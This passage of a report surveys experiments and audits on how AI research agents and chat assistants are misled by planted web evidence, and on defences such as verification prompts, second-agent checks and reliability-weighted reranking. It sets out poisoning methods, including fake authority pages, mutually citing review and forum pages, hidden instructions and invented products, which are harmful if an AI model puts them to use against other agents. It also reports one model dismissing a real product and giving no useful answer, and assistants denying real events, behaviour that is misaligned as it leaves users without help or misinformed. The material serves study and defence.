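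The three models that ran these agents were also among the five that had checked the documents. DeepSeek-V4 Pro wrote the false documents, rejected all 5,933 when asked about them directly, and then endorsed the false conclusion in 65 per cent of its DeerFlow reports when up to three documents were present. The perfect rejection rate is partly due to the method, since the researchers discarded any document that a checker accepted. The checkers also had an easier job, because they had only one document to examine and Zhu and colleagues had not put the false documents on the public web, where a search might have returned them as support. Even so, the models often failed to reject documents while writing a report that they had rejected when checking them. The SMeL Test found a similar gap, where models could name the better source but still copied from the worse one.

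False documents influenced reports much more when they appeared just before the agent began writing than when they appeared at the start of its research. When they were in the first list of search results, 40.5 per cent of reports adopted their conclusion, compared with 85.5 per cent when they were in the last list. In a third condition, the documents became available partway through and appeared only if a later search matched them, and 44.2 per cent of reports adopted the conclusion. The first two conditions make the fairer comparison because the documents always appeared in the search results.

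An agent that reads a false claim early may find contrary evidence later, or drop the claim as it condenses its notes. WebThinker, which splits a task into finer questions and compresses what it reads, adopted early claims in 27.7 per cent of reports, compared with 53.3 per cent for DeerFlow. When the document arrived just before writing, WebThinker adopted the claim in 87.7 per cent of reports and DeerFlow in 83.3 per cent. So WebThinker's advantage seems to come from having time to replace bad evidence. An agent that reads about the fuel-free unit in its last planned search should therefore search at least once more, for the test report, before it writes.

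### Prestige, style and the look of a paper

*DRNoise* tested how much a false document's influence depends on looking like a trade source, as the ProcurementPulse review does, by presenting each false answer to GPT-5.4 in three ways. Among the 81 tasks that the model had solved in the clean collection, the planted answer replaced the correct one in 84.0 per cent when it appeared in a trade-publication review, 82.7 per cent in an official audit report and 54.3 per cent in an anonymous forum post.

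An audit report should carry more weight than a trade review, but using one made no measurable difference here. The lower figure for the forum post is hard to interpret because the post was also hedged, so the model may have discounted the forum, the uncertain wording or both. Even so, the tentative, anonymous post displaced more than half of the correct answers.

Zhu and colleagues tested the effects of publisher and style separately. They told the document writer to keep prose quality equal across publishers, so that only names, addresses and similar details indicated each publisher's standing. Reports adopted the false conclusion in 61.0 per cent of cases when the publisher was prestigious, 57.7 per cent when it was middling and 46.2 per cent when it was obscure. Style made a larger difference. When the publisher was always prestigious, the rate was 61.0 per cent for an imitation research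 paper, 53.0 per cent for a blog, 44.0 per cent for a news article and 37.5 per cent for a social media post. The posts were also much shorter and had fewer supporting details, which may explain part of the gap.

If this pattern holds for technology claims, a start-up's "white paper" could mislead an agent more than the magazine article about it does, because the white paper looks like the primary record that a careful agent is supposed to look for.

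Zhu and colleagues also tested Gemini Deep Research, a commercial product. They could not insert pages into its web search, so they supplied the documents as local sources and left its online search on. Gemini adopted the false conclusion in 54 per cent of reports when the documents came from prestigious publishers, 46 per cent when they came from middling ones and 8 per cent when they came from obscure ones. It distinguished between publishers far more sharply than the open-source agents did, but this offers no protection against a false claim under a respected name. It adopted the false conclusion in 27 per cent of reports when given one document and 54 per cent when given three. An assistant may reasonably give extra weight to files a user supplies, so these rates might not apply to pages Gemini finds itself.

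### Invented products and a real one

The experiments so far used few models, but Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) compared 13 in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, using a test called SearchGEO. They saved real Google results for 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology, then replaced one or three of the ten results with pages promoting an invented product or service. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never recommended the invented product or service. GPT-5.4-mini did so in 0.8 per cent of cases and Gemini 3 Flash in 31.4 per cent, and the average for all 13 models was 13.4 per cent.

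The method of planting the claim mattered as much as the model:

| What the researchers planted | Average of 13 models | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions in a page's code | 0.3% | 2.3% |
| Hidden false evidence in a page's code | 2.4% | 18.2% |
| A false search snippet above a neutral page | 1.2% | 2.3% |
| One page that imitates an authority | 14.2% | 27.3% |
| Three kinds of page that seem to agree independently | 24.8% | 72.7% |
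| An authority, a review citing it and a forum post citing both | 37.2% | 65.9% |

Most models resisted hidden commands, but ordinary-looking evidence persuaded them more easily. The last row is close to how a technology story spreads. A company publishes a finding, a magazine reviews it, and people on a forum discuss the review. The review and the discussion both depend on the company's page, but on average three pages linked this way persuaded the models more often than three pages that did not cite one another.

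Chen and colleagues then varied the number of planted pages with Gemini 3 Flash. When the pages came from different kinds of source, the success rate rose from 39 per cent with one page to 55 with two and 77 with three. Repeating the same source had almost no effect, whereas duplicated tables swayed the models in Schuster and colleagues' experiment. Resisting repetition is some improvement, but a public relations firm can easily arrange a report, a news item and a forum thread, and an agent that counts kinds of source would treat them as three independent sources.

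Two models that almost never recommended the invented products appear to have avoided them in different ways. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often flagged the planted results as possibly coordinated and based its answers on the other results. GPT-5.4-mini searched only 1.36 times per question on average, and Chen and colleagues suggest that it relied on knowledge from its training. Relying on training works well against an invented password manager but would work badly with a real product that appeared after the model was trained.

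A model that rejected every unfamiliar product would also get a perfect score on this test, so a low acceptance rate doesn't show that a model can tell real products from fake ones. Chen and colleagues ran a small extra experiment to check for excessive suspicion, using OpenClaw, a real open-source AI assistant that people extend with add-ons called skills. They asked for a skill to handle ten high-stakes jobs, first with genuine search results and then with three planted pages promoting a skill they had invented.

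| Search results | Outcome | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | Dismissed OpenClaw or its skills as fake or unsafe | 8 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Genuine | Gave no useful answer | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Three false pages added | Recommended the invented skill | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

Claude rejected both the real product and the invented one, and GPT-5.4-mini accepted both, so neither model told them apart. GPT-5.4-mini also gave the exact command for installing the invented skill, although it had resisted nearly every invented product in the main test. In a wider version with two other families of AI add-ons, GPT-5.4-mini accepted 17 of 18 invented skills, the newer GPT-5.5 accepted 16, and Claude accepted none.

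Claude's suspicion seems to have depended on what the skill would do. When the researchers changed four of the jobs to harmless ones, such as summarising flight prices instead of booking flights, Claude no longer dismissed the real product, though it still gave no useful answer in three of the four. It also dismissed none of the real products in 11 trials with other tools. The finding therefore applies only to one product and a handful of risky jobs. Still, it shows that Claude reflexively dismissed something real, which almost none of the other experiments could have detected.

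The ranking of companies in the main test may not last or carry over to other tests. Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*, planted invented consumer brands in searches by ten mostly newer models. Claude Opus 4.8 recommended the brand in 30 to 52 per cent of cases where it had seen a planted page, depending on how elaborate the false evidence was. Across all ten models, the figures ranged from 27 to 69 per cent.

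### What prompts and second checks can do

The four teams that planted summaries, conclusions, products and brands all tried telling the agents to be more careful. The table shows how often agents gave the planted answer with and without each measure in three of the experiments. The ranges cover three models.

| Experiment | Measure | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DRNoise* | General reminder to verify | 84% | 69% |
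| *DRNoise* | Warning about summaries | 84% | 20% |
| *DRNoise* | Requirement to cite two records | 84% | 21% |
| Zhu and colleagues | Verification prompt | 60–76% | 37–57% |
| Zhu and colleagues | Second agent checks the report | 60–76% | 20–58% |
| Zhu and colleagues | Both | 60–76% | 15–62% |
| Chen and colleagues | Prompt about sources and hidden instructions | 17–31% | 6–25% |

The general reminder in *DRNoise* told GPT-5.4 to check its answer against the documents and to "keep searching to confirm rather than stopping at the first plausible answer". It raised the number of correct answers from 12 to 28. The second prompt said that a summary might state an answer directly and told the agent to trust the underlying records if the two conflicted. With that prompt, the model got 67 tasks right. Requiring two independent records led to 64 correct answers.

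The two stronger prompts describe the trap the researchers had set. They show that GPT-5.4 can avoid it with a good hint, but an agent on the open web will not know in advance what form a false page will take. Still, checking summaries against records is sensible for most technology claims. For the fuel-free unit, the agent would look for the laboratory's power log or records of fuel deliveries to the mast instead of another article.

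Zhu and colleagues used a more general prompt. It told the agent to treat everything it retrieved as unverified and to base important claims on a primary source or on independent, reliable sources. If the evidence was weak, the agent had to qualify the claim or leave it out. The prompt helped all three models, but more than a third of the reports still adopted the false conclusion.

The other defence was a second agent that checked the finished report claim by claim. It kept claims its own searches supported, corrected those the evidence contradicted, and qualified or removed the rest. Combining this agent with the prompt worked best for two of the models. With the third, Intern-S1-Pro, 62 per cent of reports still endorsed the false conclusion under the combination, slightly more than with either defence alone. The checking agent searched the same collection as the first agent, so it could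 find the planted documents again and mistake them for confirmation. A better check would start from a source the report had not used, such as the chemistry program's manual.

Chen and colleagues used a prompt to give the agent a ranking of kinds of evidence, tell it to find two or three independent sources and warn it about hidden instructions. The prompt reduced the attacks' overall success rate for all three models they tried. But with Gemini 3 Flash, the chain of pages citing one another succeeded slightly more often with the prompt (68.2 per cent) than without it (65.9 per cent). Three planted pages on different kinds of site may look like the independent sources the agent was told to find.

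Bi and colleagues measured whether a cautious prompt makes agents check more. They counted a check only if the agent searched specifically for confirmation of the brand and then opened a new page from outside the planted set. The prompt raised the share of runs with such a check from about 2 to 17 per cent, but agents still recommended the brand in 29 to 39 per cent of runs, depending on the level of false evidence. In 23 runs with the cautious prompt, an agent first took the brand seriously and then checked it, and in 17 of those it dropped the recommendation. Bi and colleagues conclude that checking rarely leads agents to correct themselves, but this small sample is more encouraging, and the bigger problem seems to be that agents rarely check.

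With the cautious prompt, the models processed about a quarter more text on average, and a judge model rated the answers of all ten as slightly less useful. Letting models reason before acting also reduced false recommendations. Without the cautious prompt, it lowered their rate by 10 and 16 percentage points in the two models that Bi and colleagues tested with reasoning on and off.

### Fringe claims are still missing from these tests

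These experiments measure credulity much better than they measure reflexive dismissal. In the main *DRNoise* test, every page written to answer the question directly was false, so an agent that ignored all such pages would have done very well. On the real web, the same agent would discard a lot of accurate reporting. The true copies in Yang and colleagues' experiment and the genuine OpenClaw results are useful controls, but neither involves a technology that specialists would find hard to believe.

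As in the experiments with conflicting documents, the planted claims are mostly ordinary, such as that a supplier delivers on time or that a chemistry program has a new keyword. We can't tell from the results so far whether an agent that accepts ordinary claims too readily would also accept a report of a machine that needs no fuel, or would doubt it because the agent has learned some physics.

As of early December 2026, no published experiment seems to have planted fringe technical claims in a research agent's search and included true ones for comparison. The closest is probably *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026), for which Yu, Wang and colleagues wrote 540 false claims at four levels of plausibility, including 129 that were implausible but coherent and 135 that were impossible. Some agents promoted a claim through messages and articles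 on a simulated web, while others searched that web, discussed the claim and decided whether to accept it.

Acceptance of the claims varied with their plausibility, and reached 96.0 per cent of the ordinary agents in the worst case. Acceptance hardly fell after the promoters stopped, because their articles stayed online and other agents had written more. But these agents were under constant pressure from their neighbours, unlike a research agent working alone. All 540 claims were false, so the experiment cannot show whether an agent that resisted them would also have resisted a surprising claim that was true.

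*PseudoBench* (2026) does use fringe science, drawn from 8,484 items on Wikipedia and a Chinese forum for unorthodox theories. It tested whether seven agents would design, run and write up studies in support of pseudoscientific claims. The agents seldom refused, and resisted less when a claim had the form and language of real science. But here the user supplies the claim and asks for support, so an agent may comply without having been persuaded by anything it read.

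*Toward Evaluation Frameworks for Multi-Agent Scientific AI Systems* (2026) proposes testing AI systems with invented physical phenomena, preferably ones that are surprising but not impossible. Its example is LK-99, a material that researchers reported in 2023 to be a superconductor at room temperature and ordinary pressure. Theorists offered several plausible explanations before others showed that the claim was wrong, so an agent that looked only for a possible mechanism would have found one.

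A more direct test could combine that idea with the paired design of *DRNoise*. Researchers could collect surprising technology claims made after the models were trained, some later proved true and others proved false, and write a trade article about each in the same style. The agent would be able to find the test report if it looked. Comparing its answers with and without the article would show how much the article changed them, and including true claims would show whether the agent doubted false claims more than true ones.

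Such a test should also include the products people use. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 34 studies, published up to September 2026, of attacks on research agents and related search systems and defences against them. None followed planted content through a commercial product from the search to the finished report. Zhu and colleagues' test of Gemini Deep Research comes close, but they gave the agent the documents directly instead of having it choose them from search results.

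## Tests of assistants in public use

ChatGPT and Gemini combine live search, a ranking of the results and safeguards that most of the laboratory agents lacked. Auditors test all of this together by asking a public assistant about a claim that is already circulating and judging the answer. They cannot take the false pages off the web and ask again, so they learn less than experimenters do about why an assistant failed.

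### False stories spread by governments

For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the American broadcaster NPR worked with NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites. They chose 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025, and wrote two questions about each story, one neutral ("did this happen?") and one that assumed it was true ("why did this happen?"). In mid-July 2026 NewsGuard put all 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude. NPR put them to four search engines and collected the AI summaries that three of the engines show above their results.

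NPR's reporters judged the answers against NewsGuard's fact checks. They counted an answer as a debunk only if it challenged the story at the start, analysed it accurately somewhere in the body and reached the right conclusion. The chatbots did this about three-quarters of the time. Russia had shelled a historic monastery, and every chatbot that was asked why Ukraine had bombed it rejected the premise.

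NPR compared chatbots with search engines by counting only the worst failures. An AI answer failed if it never challenged the false story, and a search engine failed if every relevant link on its first page repeated the story uncritically. By this measure, the chatbots did better than the search engines and the AI summaries did worse. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, Bing's failed to debunk most of them, and DuckDuckGo's were in between.

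The rule favours long answers, since one late caveat is enough to avoid the worst grade. When asked about a claim that Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed it to the magazine *Le Point*, which had published no such story. The claim came from a video impersonating the magazine. Meta AI didn't mention until the sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation. A busy reader could easily miss that, just as a research agent could miss the ninth paragraph of the article about the fuel-free unit.

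### The sources behind the answers

An answer can be right and still rest on poor sources. Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025) examined the sources assistants use in *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*. They took 100 claims that fact-checkers had already debunked, 20 each on health, climate change, American politics, the war in Ukraine and local affairs. In the second half of 2025, they put every claim to GPT-4o, GPT-5, Perplexity and Qwen Chat through the public websites. They worded each claim six ways, three as a user who wanted to check it and three as a user who believed it, for a total of 600 conversations per assistant.

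The researchers graded the cited sites mainly with ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that scores news outlets. They then used a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, to check whether the cited pages supported each statement in the answers.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Perplexity | Qwen Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rated sources that were credible | 75% | 71% | 86% | 80% |
| Rated sources that were not credible | 2.3% | 2.0% | 0.7% | 1.1% |
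| Answers that cited a disinformation site | 14% | 15% | 3.5% | 4% |
| Statements that the cited pages supported | 83% | 85% | 86% | 74% |
| Answers that cited a fact-checking site | 89% | 90% | 80% | 63% |

The remaining rated sources, such as social media, were of mixed quality. GPT-4o and GPT-5 cited an average of 14 and 20 sources per answer, so even with a 2 per cent share of bad sources, about one answer in seven cited a disinformation site. Perplexity cited only six sources per answer. Qwen Chat rarely used a bad source, but when it did, about 60 per cent of the factual statements in the answer were based on such sources.

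When the user seemed to believe the claim, the share of bad sources rose only slightly for GPT-4o, from 1.8 to 2.7 per cent, and hardly changed for Perplexity. GPT-5 cited credible sources more often when it automatically switched to a slower "thinking" mode (86 per cent, against 70 per cent without it). But it switched in only 58 conversations, which may have differed from the rest in other ways.

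None of these measures shows whether the assistant reached the right verdict. The page that supports a statement may itself be wrong. An unsupported statement can also be true. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), which similarly checked Google's AI summaries, describes one that said tickets for the Coachella festival were available on the ticket site AXS. No cited page mentioned AXS, though the tickets may well have been there. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of research on how websites get AI systems to cite them, reports that about 11 per cent of 98,020 statements in Google's summaries lacked sufficient support.

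### Before and after a fact check

Vykopal and colleagues chose claims that had already been debunked, whereas the British fact-checking charity Full Fact tested assistants on claims its reporters were still checking. From February 2026, the reporters wrote a neutral question about each claim and put it to three Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT just before publishing their article, and again afterwards. In an August 2026 analysis, Full Fact listed 39 major errors from the first five months, 33 before publication and six after. It doesn't give the total number of questions, so readers can't calculate an error rate.

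Most of the errors concerned pictures and videos. Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro all accepted a fake photograph of a damaged Ryanair cabin window, then corrected themselves once the fact check was online. Grok and one Gemini model also used the fact check to correct their answers about a fake image of the Earth from the Artemis II Moon mission, but two other Gemini models continued to call the image real. Other outlets may have debunked some of the same claims in the meantime, so the fact checks may not be the only reason for the corrections.

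In a few of the errors on the list, the assistant rejected something true. Gemini 3.1 Pro called genuine footage of a 2020 market fire AI-generated, and repeated this after Full Fact had published the footage's real origin. Grok denied that the party Reform UK had said it would keep free prescriptions in Wales. Grok also corrected an invented quotation from Zohran Mamdani, but in the new answer it said that Mamdani was not the mayor of New York.

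Google objected that Full Fact had tested out-of-date models through a developer channel, and reported that its own website consistently debunked the same claims when it retested them. OpenAI also objected to the use of a developer channel. It added that the questions contained links to social media posts instead of the images, which could matter a lot when the question is whether a photograph is real.

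### One invented page

In February 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain tested AI assistants by posting a false page on a personal website. The page ranked technology journalists by how many hot dogs they could eat, with Germain in first place, and cited an invented contest in South Dakota. Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026) reports that the page took 20 minutes to write. Within a day ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews were repeating the ranking, but Claude did not.

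The subject made this easy. Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything* points out that Google's data show a flat line for searches about it, so Germain's page had no competition. The page was also the only evidence on the question. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain says that Katie Notopoulos, a Business Insider reporter, published a rival page about a later contest, but the assistant still named Germain. By then several blog posts and a BBC article had repeated the first claim. Germain suspects that this coverage explains the result, even though the BBC article called the claim false.

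The journalist's claim was harmless, but companies use the same method to sell things. Germain cites a study in which ChatGPT was asked for the best product of some kind. In about 44 per cent of cases, it relied on a blog post in which a company ranked itself first. A start-up that sells fuel-free generators could quickly publish such a post.

### Where errors about fresh news arise

*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots on ordinary news, most of it true and only hours old. On each of 14 days in February 2026, the researchers generated multiple-choice questions from that day's BBC articles in six languages, 2,100 in all, with five options each. The chatbots answered with web search switched on, and a program marked the answers. Gemini 3 Flash got 95.6 per cent right, Grok 4 95.0, Gemini 3 Pro 93.7, Claude 4.5 Sonnet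 90.4, GPT-5 85.0 and the older GPT-4o mini 69.0. These scores are an upper bound, because they fell by about 16 percentage points when the researchers removed the answer options on one day in April.

Three language models then sorted the 1,497 errors by cause. In 38.8 per cent the chatbot had found nothing relevant enough. In another 32.7 per cent it had found a page on the right topic with different details. A BBC Hindi article, for example, gave India's share of the world's merchant sailors as 7 per cent, but the chatbots found English pages that gave 10 to 12 per cent and answered from those. Misreading the correct page accounted for only 3.3 per cent of errors.

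This suggests that, for a technology story, searching for the test report matters more than reading it. Lost qualifiers such as "proposed" caused only 23 errors, but that may be because a multiple-choice question gives a model little chance to drop them. A research agent that writes several pages has many more chances to do so.

In 123 of the 12,600 answers, about 1 per cent, the chatbot found evidence but overrode it with its own reasoning or prior beliefs, so the models seldom rejected what they had read in ordinary news. Gemini 3 Pro did this most, in 21 per cent of its errors, compared with 6 to 10 per cent for the others. However, the questions were about details such as a host city or a date, and a model has little reason to treat one city as less plausible than another.

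The chatbots did much worse when the question contained a mistake. Suzgun and colleagues altered one fact in each of 100 questions, for instance by crediting a figure to the Heritage Foundation when the article credited the Center for Progressive Reform. They also added the option "insufficient information to answer".

| | Noticed the false premise | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 59% | 70% |
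| Gemini 3 Pro | 80% | 55% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 78% | 46% |
| GPT-5 | 36% | 19% |

The same four assistants had scored between 88 and 96 per cent on the unaltered questions. Claude often pointed out the mistake, which at least warns the user, but then chose a wrong option. GPT-5 accepted the false premise 64 per cent of the time.

### Real events that assistants denied

On 3 January 2026 American forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Hours later the magazine Wired asked several assistants about it. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web* (2026), an analysis by Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism, quotes ChatGPT's reply: "That didn't happen." Perplexity replied that "the premise of your question is not supported by credible reporting". It added that Maduro was still president as of late 2025, and that any sensational claims probably came from misinformation.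 Marcus's *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news* reports that Claude and Google's assistant got the news right.

Wired attributed the errors to old training data, which for this version of ChatGPT ended in September 2024. The Tow Center disagreed. When its researchers asked ChatGPT the same question on 5 January, it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is very unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the first answer was probably wrong because ChatGPT did not search. Searching takes time and money, and an automatic router determines which questions trigger it. One retest can't show why the router's output changed, and far more coverage was available by the time of the retest.

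Perplexity's spokesperson told Wired that the company's system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and so devoted less computing power to it. If so, the assistant checked the question less because it was strange, although strange questions are the ones that most need a search. A question about a generator that runs without fuel might well trigger a similar filter.

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Google's Gemini 3 in November 2025, a day before its release, and it denied that the year was 2025. When he offered real articles as proof, it called them fabricated, according to Storyboard18's *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock'* (2025). Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* explains that the model's training data ended in 2024 and that it had no internet connection at first. Once Karpathy switched on the search tool, the model accepted the date and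 apologised.

A search does not always stop an assistant from treating real news as fiction. In February 2026, the blog post *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* published extracts from Gemini 3 Pro's written reasoning about current affairs. When asked who led the US Department of War, the model searched, found news from 2026 and described it as "alternate reality or satire". When asked for the best current language models, it classed GPT-5.2 and Grok 4 as fictional projections, although both were real products. Its final answers were nearly always reasonable, because it treated the search results as true for the sake of the exercise. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* describes another case, in which Gemini 3 edited a factual newsletter about AI as if it were fiction and took GPT-5 for an invented model.

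These are anecdotes, and people share the absurd ones. The last two are still useful here because the models dismissed a technology that had appeared after their training. NPR's scorers asked only about false stories and rewarded chatbots for rejecting the premise of a question. Perplexity's answer about Maduro was the kind of rejection they were looking for.

### How old knowledge leads to denial

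ChatGPT's training knowledge was sixteen months old on the day of the raid, and so was its prior for current events. Suppose, using invented figures, that the chance of the United States capturing a given hostile president is 1 in 1,000 in any month, and that people are 20 times as likely to ask about such a capture if it has happened. If a model assumes that only a month has passed, it starts at 0.1 per cent and reaches about 2 per cent after reading the question, which makes a denial look safe. If it allows for sixteen months, it starts at 1.6 per cent and reaches about 24 per cent, which is much too high for a denial and a good reason to search.

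Gemini's accusation of fakery can come from the same kind of reasoning. Suppose a model assigns a 99.9 per cent probability to the year still being 2024, and a user is 50 times as likely to produce an article dated November 2025 if that is the real date than if it is still 2024. After one article, the model should still assign a probability of about 95 per cent to 2024, which would mean the article is fake. A second article from the same user adds little, but search results are stronger evidence because the user doesn't control them.

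The reasoning is valid, but the 99.9 per cent is a bad starting point. People use a model for months or years after its training ends, so it should expect today's date to be later than anything in its data. Some models seem able to detect when a question is about something after their training data ends. *LLMLagBench* (2025), a test that locates the end of a model's training data by asking about dated events, found that Gemini 2.5 Flash declined 99 per cent of questions about events after that point. The small Gemma 3 4B declined only 13 per cent. Declining doesn't help a user much, but it does less harm than telling them that a real event never took place.

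Every model's training data stop at some date, so that alone can't explain why Gemini so persistently doubted the current date. An interpretability team at Google DeepMind looked for the cause in *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*. The team gave models 800 prompts to summarise documents dated 2026 and counted how often they expressed doubt about the date. They then took a version of Gemini 3 Flash from before fine-tuning (the stage in which a model learns from example answers) and fine-tuned it on 10,000 prompts from Olmo, another developer's model. The doubt persisted when Gemini 3.1 Pro had written the example answers, but not when the answers came from Olmo's own training set. So the doubt came largely from the example answers, and a developer who used different ones could probably avoid much of it.

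Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy specialist who tests AI search tools, told NPR that asking a chatbot to look at the evidence and sources again usually produces a better answer. If the assistant has not yet searched, the second request may prompt it to do so.

### Why the rates differ so much

About a quarter of the chatbot answers in NPR's test fell short of a debunk. In Zhu and colleagues' laboratory experiment, a single planted document got its false conclusion into more than half of the reports. The two tests differ in several ways, so these results don't show that public products are twice as safe.

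The tests probably differ most in what other sources the assistant could find. Well-known propaganda attracts fact checks, and nine in ten of the ChatGPT answers that Vykopal and colleagues collected cited a fact-checking site. Zhu and colleagues invented their false conclusions, so no fact checks existed. Morgan Wack, a researcher who has audited similar products, told NPR that such products give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. Germain's hot dog page is the extreme case, because it was false and no other source contradicted it.

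A false page on the open web also has to rank high enough for the assistant to see it, whereas the experimenters made sure that their documents would reach the agent. Germain's page ranked high enough and Notopoulos's apparently didn't, though both made the same sort of claim.

Products from the same company can also behave differently. In *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future*, a user reports that Gemini, running inside a coding tool, gave invented links about a current war and then said that 2026 had not arrived yet. Google's ordinary Gemini website gave the same user several good links. An audit through a developer channel may therefore overstate the errors that the public sees, as Google and OpenAI complained to Full Fact. It may still be a fair test for a company that builds its own research agent on that channel.

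Developers also change how readily their products answer. In 2025 NewsGuard found that the leading chatbots had stopped declining questions about the news and had become more likely to repeat falsehoods (Axios, *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation*, 2025). Developers sometimes change how their products respond to the specific questions an auditor used. Bing no longer shows an AI summary for the questions it failed that NPR sent to Microsoft, and Google has updated some of its answers. Repeating the test with the same 30 questions would probably show an improvement, whether or not the products had got better at judging new claims.

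### From public affairs to obscure technology

The audits mostly cover politics, war, health and climate, and their good results depend on conditions that rarely hold for a new generator or battery. Few fact-checking organisations examine a start-up's power measurements. BBC articles are prominent and easy to find, and Suzgun and colleagues expect lower scores with less well-indexed sources. The closest comparison in Vykopal and colleagues' data is local affairs, which receive little coverage. Credible sources supported only 53 to 67 per cent of the assistants' statements on local affairs, compared with 81 to 87 per cent on health.

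The measures of source quality would also work badly for trade stories about new technology. Media Bias/Fact Check rates about 8,000 sites, and Vykopal and colleagues left unrated sites out of the credibility figures, so a small battery news site might not be counted. A respected trade magazine would count as credible even when its story was false, as Aviation Week's was when it announced a Soviet nuclear-powered bomber. With state propaganda, knowing who published a story often helps a lot in judging whether it is true. When researchers asked how many people had signed a petition against Taiwan's president, ChatGPT's answer included a note that the figures seemed to come from Chinese state media. For a trade story about a new device, an assistant needs to check who measured the device's output and how.

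Many technology claims are also unresolved when someone asks about them. NPR's scorers could mark an answer as right or wrong because they knew that Russia had shelled the monastery. A scale that runs from debunk to fail does not fit a claim that is probably true but unconfirmed, such as the nuclear-powered flight of the Burevestnik missile.

Evidence from professional fields is scarce. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), which tests research agents on investment reports, found that readers could not verify 10 to 20 per cent of the agents' claims from the cited pages. One report stated that Britain's competition regulator had closed an investigation into Amazon in February 2024, but cited a government page that gave the date as 3 November. Investment researchers can at least check claims against company filings and official records. For the fuel-free unit, an assistant might find only one magazine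 article and the start-up's own website, which is more like what it found about hot dogs than what it found about the monastery.

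## Systems that score the reliability of sources

Developers can handle some of the weighing of sources outside the model. The search software that supplies a model with documents usually ranks them by similarity, a measure of how closely a document's meaning matches the question. A false article about fuel-free generators matches a question about them as well as a true one does. Several teams have therefore added a separate reliability score, which they get by rating publishers in advance, measuring how far sources agree, or having software judge each document.

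### Ratings fixed in advance

The simplest method gives each type of source a fixed weight. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, rank documents by this formula:

score = similarity × reliability weight

The weight is 0.95 for peer-reviewed papers, 0.90 for government pages, 0.75 for established news, 0.70 for reports by organisations, 0.50 for blogs and 0.35 for unknown sources. These values are assumptions about health information, not measurements. The software fetches the 15 most similar documents, re-sorts them by the new score and passes the top five to the model.

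Suppose a search about the fuel-free unit returns three documents, with these invented similarities:

| Document | Similarity | Weight | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blog post repeating the start-up's announcement | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Article in the power magazine | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Laboratory's test report in a peer-reviewed journal | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.68 |

By similarity alone, the blog post comes first and the test report last. The weights narrowly reverse that order. If the laboratory had put the same report on its own website, it would count as an organisation's report and score 0.50, so the magazine article would overtake it. If the software could not tell what kind of source it was, the report would score 0.25 and fall below the blog post as well, even though its measurements had not changed. The start-up's white paper would also count as an organisation's report and get the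 same weight as a report on the laboratory's website.

Vocabulary also affects the ranking. A manager may ask about masts and diesel, and a magazine article uses similar words, whereas a test report may discuss continuous load and metered output. If that difference lowered the report's similarity from 0.72 to 0.69, the magazine article would rank above even the journal version.

Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon tested the method with ten questions and 120 health documents, ten of which were false and closely matched the questions. The share of on-topic documents in the top five results rose from 48 to 72 per cent. The share of false documents fell only from 32 to 28 per cent, although every false document carried a label with a low weight. That share fell for four questions, stayed the same for four and rose for two. The weights lower the ranking of honest blogs as well as false ones,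 which can leave room for a false document that matches the question well. False documents labelled as a more trusted type of source, such as an invented study marked as peer-reviewed, were even harder to keep out.

Milder weights would do less damage when a label is wrong, but they also help less. On four of the questions, weights that differed by at most 0.25 raised the on-topic share from 50 to 55 per cent, while the standard weights raised it to 80 per cent.

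### Reliability inferred from agreement

Fixed ratings need someone to rate every kind of source. Truth discovery, a family of methods that is older than today's language models, estimates the sources and the facts together. The reasoning is circular, since a source is reliable if its facts are right, and a fact is probably right if reliable sources state it. The software gets round this by starting with a guess and improving it in steps:

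1. Give every source the same reliability.
2. For each question, add up the weight behind each answer and provisionally accept the winner.
3. Estimate each source's reliability again from how often it gave the accepted answers.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

At Google, Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues (2015), in *Knowledge-Based Trust*, applied a probabilistic version of this approach to 2.8 billion facts that software had extracted from the web, and scored 119 million pages. They estimated separately whether a page stated a fact and whether the fact was true, because the software often misread pages and its errors could otherwise lower a good website's score.

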